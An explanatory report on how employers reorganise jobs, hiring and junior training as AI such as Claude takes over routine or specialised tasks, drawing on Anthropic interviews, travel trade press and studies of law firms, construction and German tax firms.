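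One executive found that staff were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. An employer can't redesign a job without knowing which tasks AI now does. Claude's usage data would show those tasks as covered, even though the job description, pay and number of posts had stayed the same.

### The search for cases in Anthropic's example occupations

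No travel agency, technical writing team, school or property manager appears to have published a good account of how it handed its covered tasks to AI and what then happened to job titles, pay and junior posts. Faisal's list of businesses from Anthropic's interviews includes law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies and publishers, but none of these four types.

The closest example of job redesign comes from travel. *Experimental to Essential*, Parkinson's article in the trade publication Travel Market Report, describes AI as already a practical business tool for travel advisers. Presumably the adviser still checks an itinerary before a client sees it, but that is a guess.

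The evidence is better on which work is hard for AI. Andrew Jordan, chief technology officer of Travelport, which connects airlines and hotels to travel agencies, told Mills (2026) in *Seeking Value* that delayed and rerouted flights were the hardest part of servicing a trip with AI. Travelport sells booking technology, and a business partner presented the interview, but a supplier has little reason to exaggerate what AI can't do. Jordan's answer supports counting help with disrupted trips as skilled work that travel agents keep, although O*NET's task list leaves it out.

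The trade press is also discussing which customers human travel advisers will keep. In *Agentic AI Can Book the Trip*, Saltzman asks what place advisers have if AI can do all the basics. In another article, *Is A.I. Pushing Travel Advisors More Toward Luxury?*, she raises the possibility that advisers may need wealthy clients to survive, since those clients are the ones to whom relationships matter most. A move to luxury travel could reduce the number of advisers but make their work more demanding, which is the opposite of deskilling.

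Reports on property management describe software that answers tenants, but not what happened to the assistants who used to answer them. In schools, it is often unclear whether a teacher or a student asked Claude for the work. There is even less evidence about technical writers. The best examples therefore come from other workplaces in Anthropic's interviews, as Neely and Huxiu describe them.

| Workplace | What AI does | Who works with the output | What changed for staff |
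|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | Drafts some legal documents | Junior and senior lawyers together | Juniors learn by reviewing instead of drafting |
| Company that approves documents | Checks documents against the rules | Human reviewers | Over 90% fewer planned hires |
| Construction company | Collects site reports and writes a daily summary | Not stated | Project managers spend more time with clients |
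| Company that needs data analysis | Writes database queries | Executives | No junior analysts |

Huxiu mentions no change in pay for the workers in the first three cases.

### Choices when AI takes the harder tasks

An employer whose staff no longer do the hardest part of a job can hire people with less training, keep the experts to check the AI's work, or give the experts new tasks.

Less trained people at these companies took on specialised work, but most of the examples are of existing employees rather than new hires. Huxiu describes a former airport operations manager who built software to track vehicles, and quality-control staff at a chemical plant who built a program to monitor filtration. The plant staff learned from Claude that the programming language they were using was called Python. At a law firm, an assistant's AI-drafted letters were so much better than his colleagues' that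 two partners asked him how he wrote his prompts, but he preferred to keep his methods to himself.

These people aren't necessarily replacing experts. Of about 100 pieces of AI-built software the researchers could classify, 80% automated something people had been doing by hand, according to Faisal. Many of the companies would probably never have paid a developer to automate the work.

Someone also has to notice mistakes and maintain what AI has built. The chief investment officer of one company found that AI had based financial forecasts on outdated assumptions. The operations director at a large law firm gave up on building a recruitment dashboard with AI because a ready-made one cost $30 to $100 a month and the firm's recruiters couldn't be expected to maintain software. A travel agency that hired friendly beginners to sell Claude's itineraries would likewise need someone who could notice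 and fix an impossible connection.

Evidence on whether companies hire more beginners is mixed. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* cites a study of nearly 22,000 firms in which the heaviest spenders on AI increased their staff by 10.2% over two years, mainly in entry-level roles. But these firms spent an average of only $33 per employee a month, which makes it doubtful that AI caused so much growth.

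*Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that the entry-level share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from nearly 30% to 9% after March 2025. Outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's report, which came out shortly before a possible stock market listing. Even so, the figures are not evidence that easier programming has helped beginners get jobs there.

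Keeping experts as reviewers depends on their cooperation. The company with the document-checking tool hoped that each reviewer would get through twice as many documents. Some reviewers now finish a document in two minutes, while others still take more than ten. Managers struggled to persuade reviewers to accept double the workload and considered giving out gift cards. Neely reports the cut in planned hiring as a decision the company had made, while Huxiu presents it as a hope, so it is unclear how many posts the tool will save.

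Companies also need experts to write the prompts, design the process and judge the results. One employee told the interviewers that helping with such a project would be like building his own coffin. Experts might be more willing to help if companies promised to keep them on as reviewers, though Huxiu doesn't mention any company that tried this.

Reviewing can become a large part of the job. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic employees spend about 22% of their time managing Claude agents, more than twice the share a year earlier. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. At that ratio, employees could hardly have checked everything the agents did.

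Experts can also take on work that nobody had time for or that someone else used to do. Some companies in the interviews combined product management, design, programming and testing in one role. Others had one person look after a customer from first contact through after-sales support. Faisal reports that the most valuable uses of AI involved this kind of reorganisation. One chief technology officer called Claude a terrible product manager because deciding which features matter depends on taste, so choosing what to build is the expert work that remains at his company.

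The German tax advisers expected something similar. After learning how much computers could do, they were more likely to think that writing prompts, working with legal technology and checking quality would become relevant to their staff. Peter McCrory, the Anthropic economist, told Goldman that delegation skills might become more important. He cited research in which people with better managerial skills got more out of AI.

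New work has to fit the rest of the company, though. One equipment maker could easily have used AI to translate its product's interface into ten languages, but dropped the idea because it had no customer service staff who spoke them. Help with disrupted trips is a more promising addition for a travel agency, because customers already need it and AI still handles it badly.

### Choices when AI takes the routine tasks

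When AI takes over routine work, an employer can widen the expert's role, cut jobs, or keep some of that work for beginners to learn from.

The construction company's project managers are the closest parallel to Anthropic's property managers. They used to phone every building site each morning to ask about progress, then write a daily report for the client. An AI agent can now do this, and the project managers use the time to discuss more important matters with clients.

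A property manager who no longer keeps sales records could likewise spend more time with lenders, which would make her job more demanding. Or her employer could give her more buildings, in which case she would do more of the same work, not necessarily with more skill, and the company might need fewer managers. Neither change guarantees her a raise, and the German employers expected profits to grow much more than wages.

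Companies can cut posts most easily before anyone holds them because, as Neely points out, a hiring freeze doesn't need the announcement or consultation that redundancies do. The company without junior analysts decided it could manage without them because its executives could use AI to query its data themselves. Neely objects that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries. If the executives never learned this either, a wrong answer may go unnoticed.

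McCrory, who studies these effects, told Goldman that he gives Claude increasingly sophisticated tasks that he might have given to a research assistant if he had one.

Outside contractors are also easy to cut. Nine of the companies Anthropic interviewed reduced outsourcing of work such as software development, customer service and legal services, and one financial company dropped more than 100 contractors abroad. The junior jobs lost along with routine work may therefore be at another firm in another country, so the losses wouldn't appear in the employer's own headcount or in American job statistics. But cuts don't follow automatically. The tax firms kept planning to hire clerks even though a computer could supposedly do all of their tasks.

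The law firm is the best example of an employer that tried to protect training. Its junior lawyers no longer needed to draft some documents from scratch, but the firm worried that lawyers who had never written such documents couldn't judge the quality of AI's drafts. Juniors and seniors now review and correct those drafts together.

This also keeps the junior and senior lawyers talking to each other, which can otherwise happen less. One engineer told Anthropic's societal impacts team that junior colleagues came to them with questions less often. The arrangement takes up senior lawyers' time, and Huxiu gives no results on how well the juniors are learning. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who had AI write code learned most when they worked to understand it afterwards. Juniors at the law firm would probably learn more if they had to find the faults in a draft before the senior lawyer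 pointed them out.

German tax firms planned additional training mainly through specialised courses and certifications. These are a weaker substitute because they can teach someone to use new software, but not to recognise when an experienced adviser would distrust its answer.

A property manager could combine the two approaches at little expense. Claude could review all the rents, and the assistant could review one in ten without seeing Claude's answers, then explain any differences to the manager. The assistant would still learn what makes a building profitable, and the manager would get a regular check on Claude's work.
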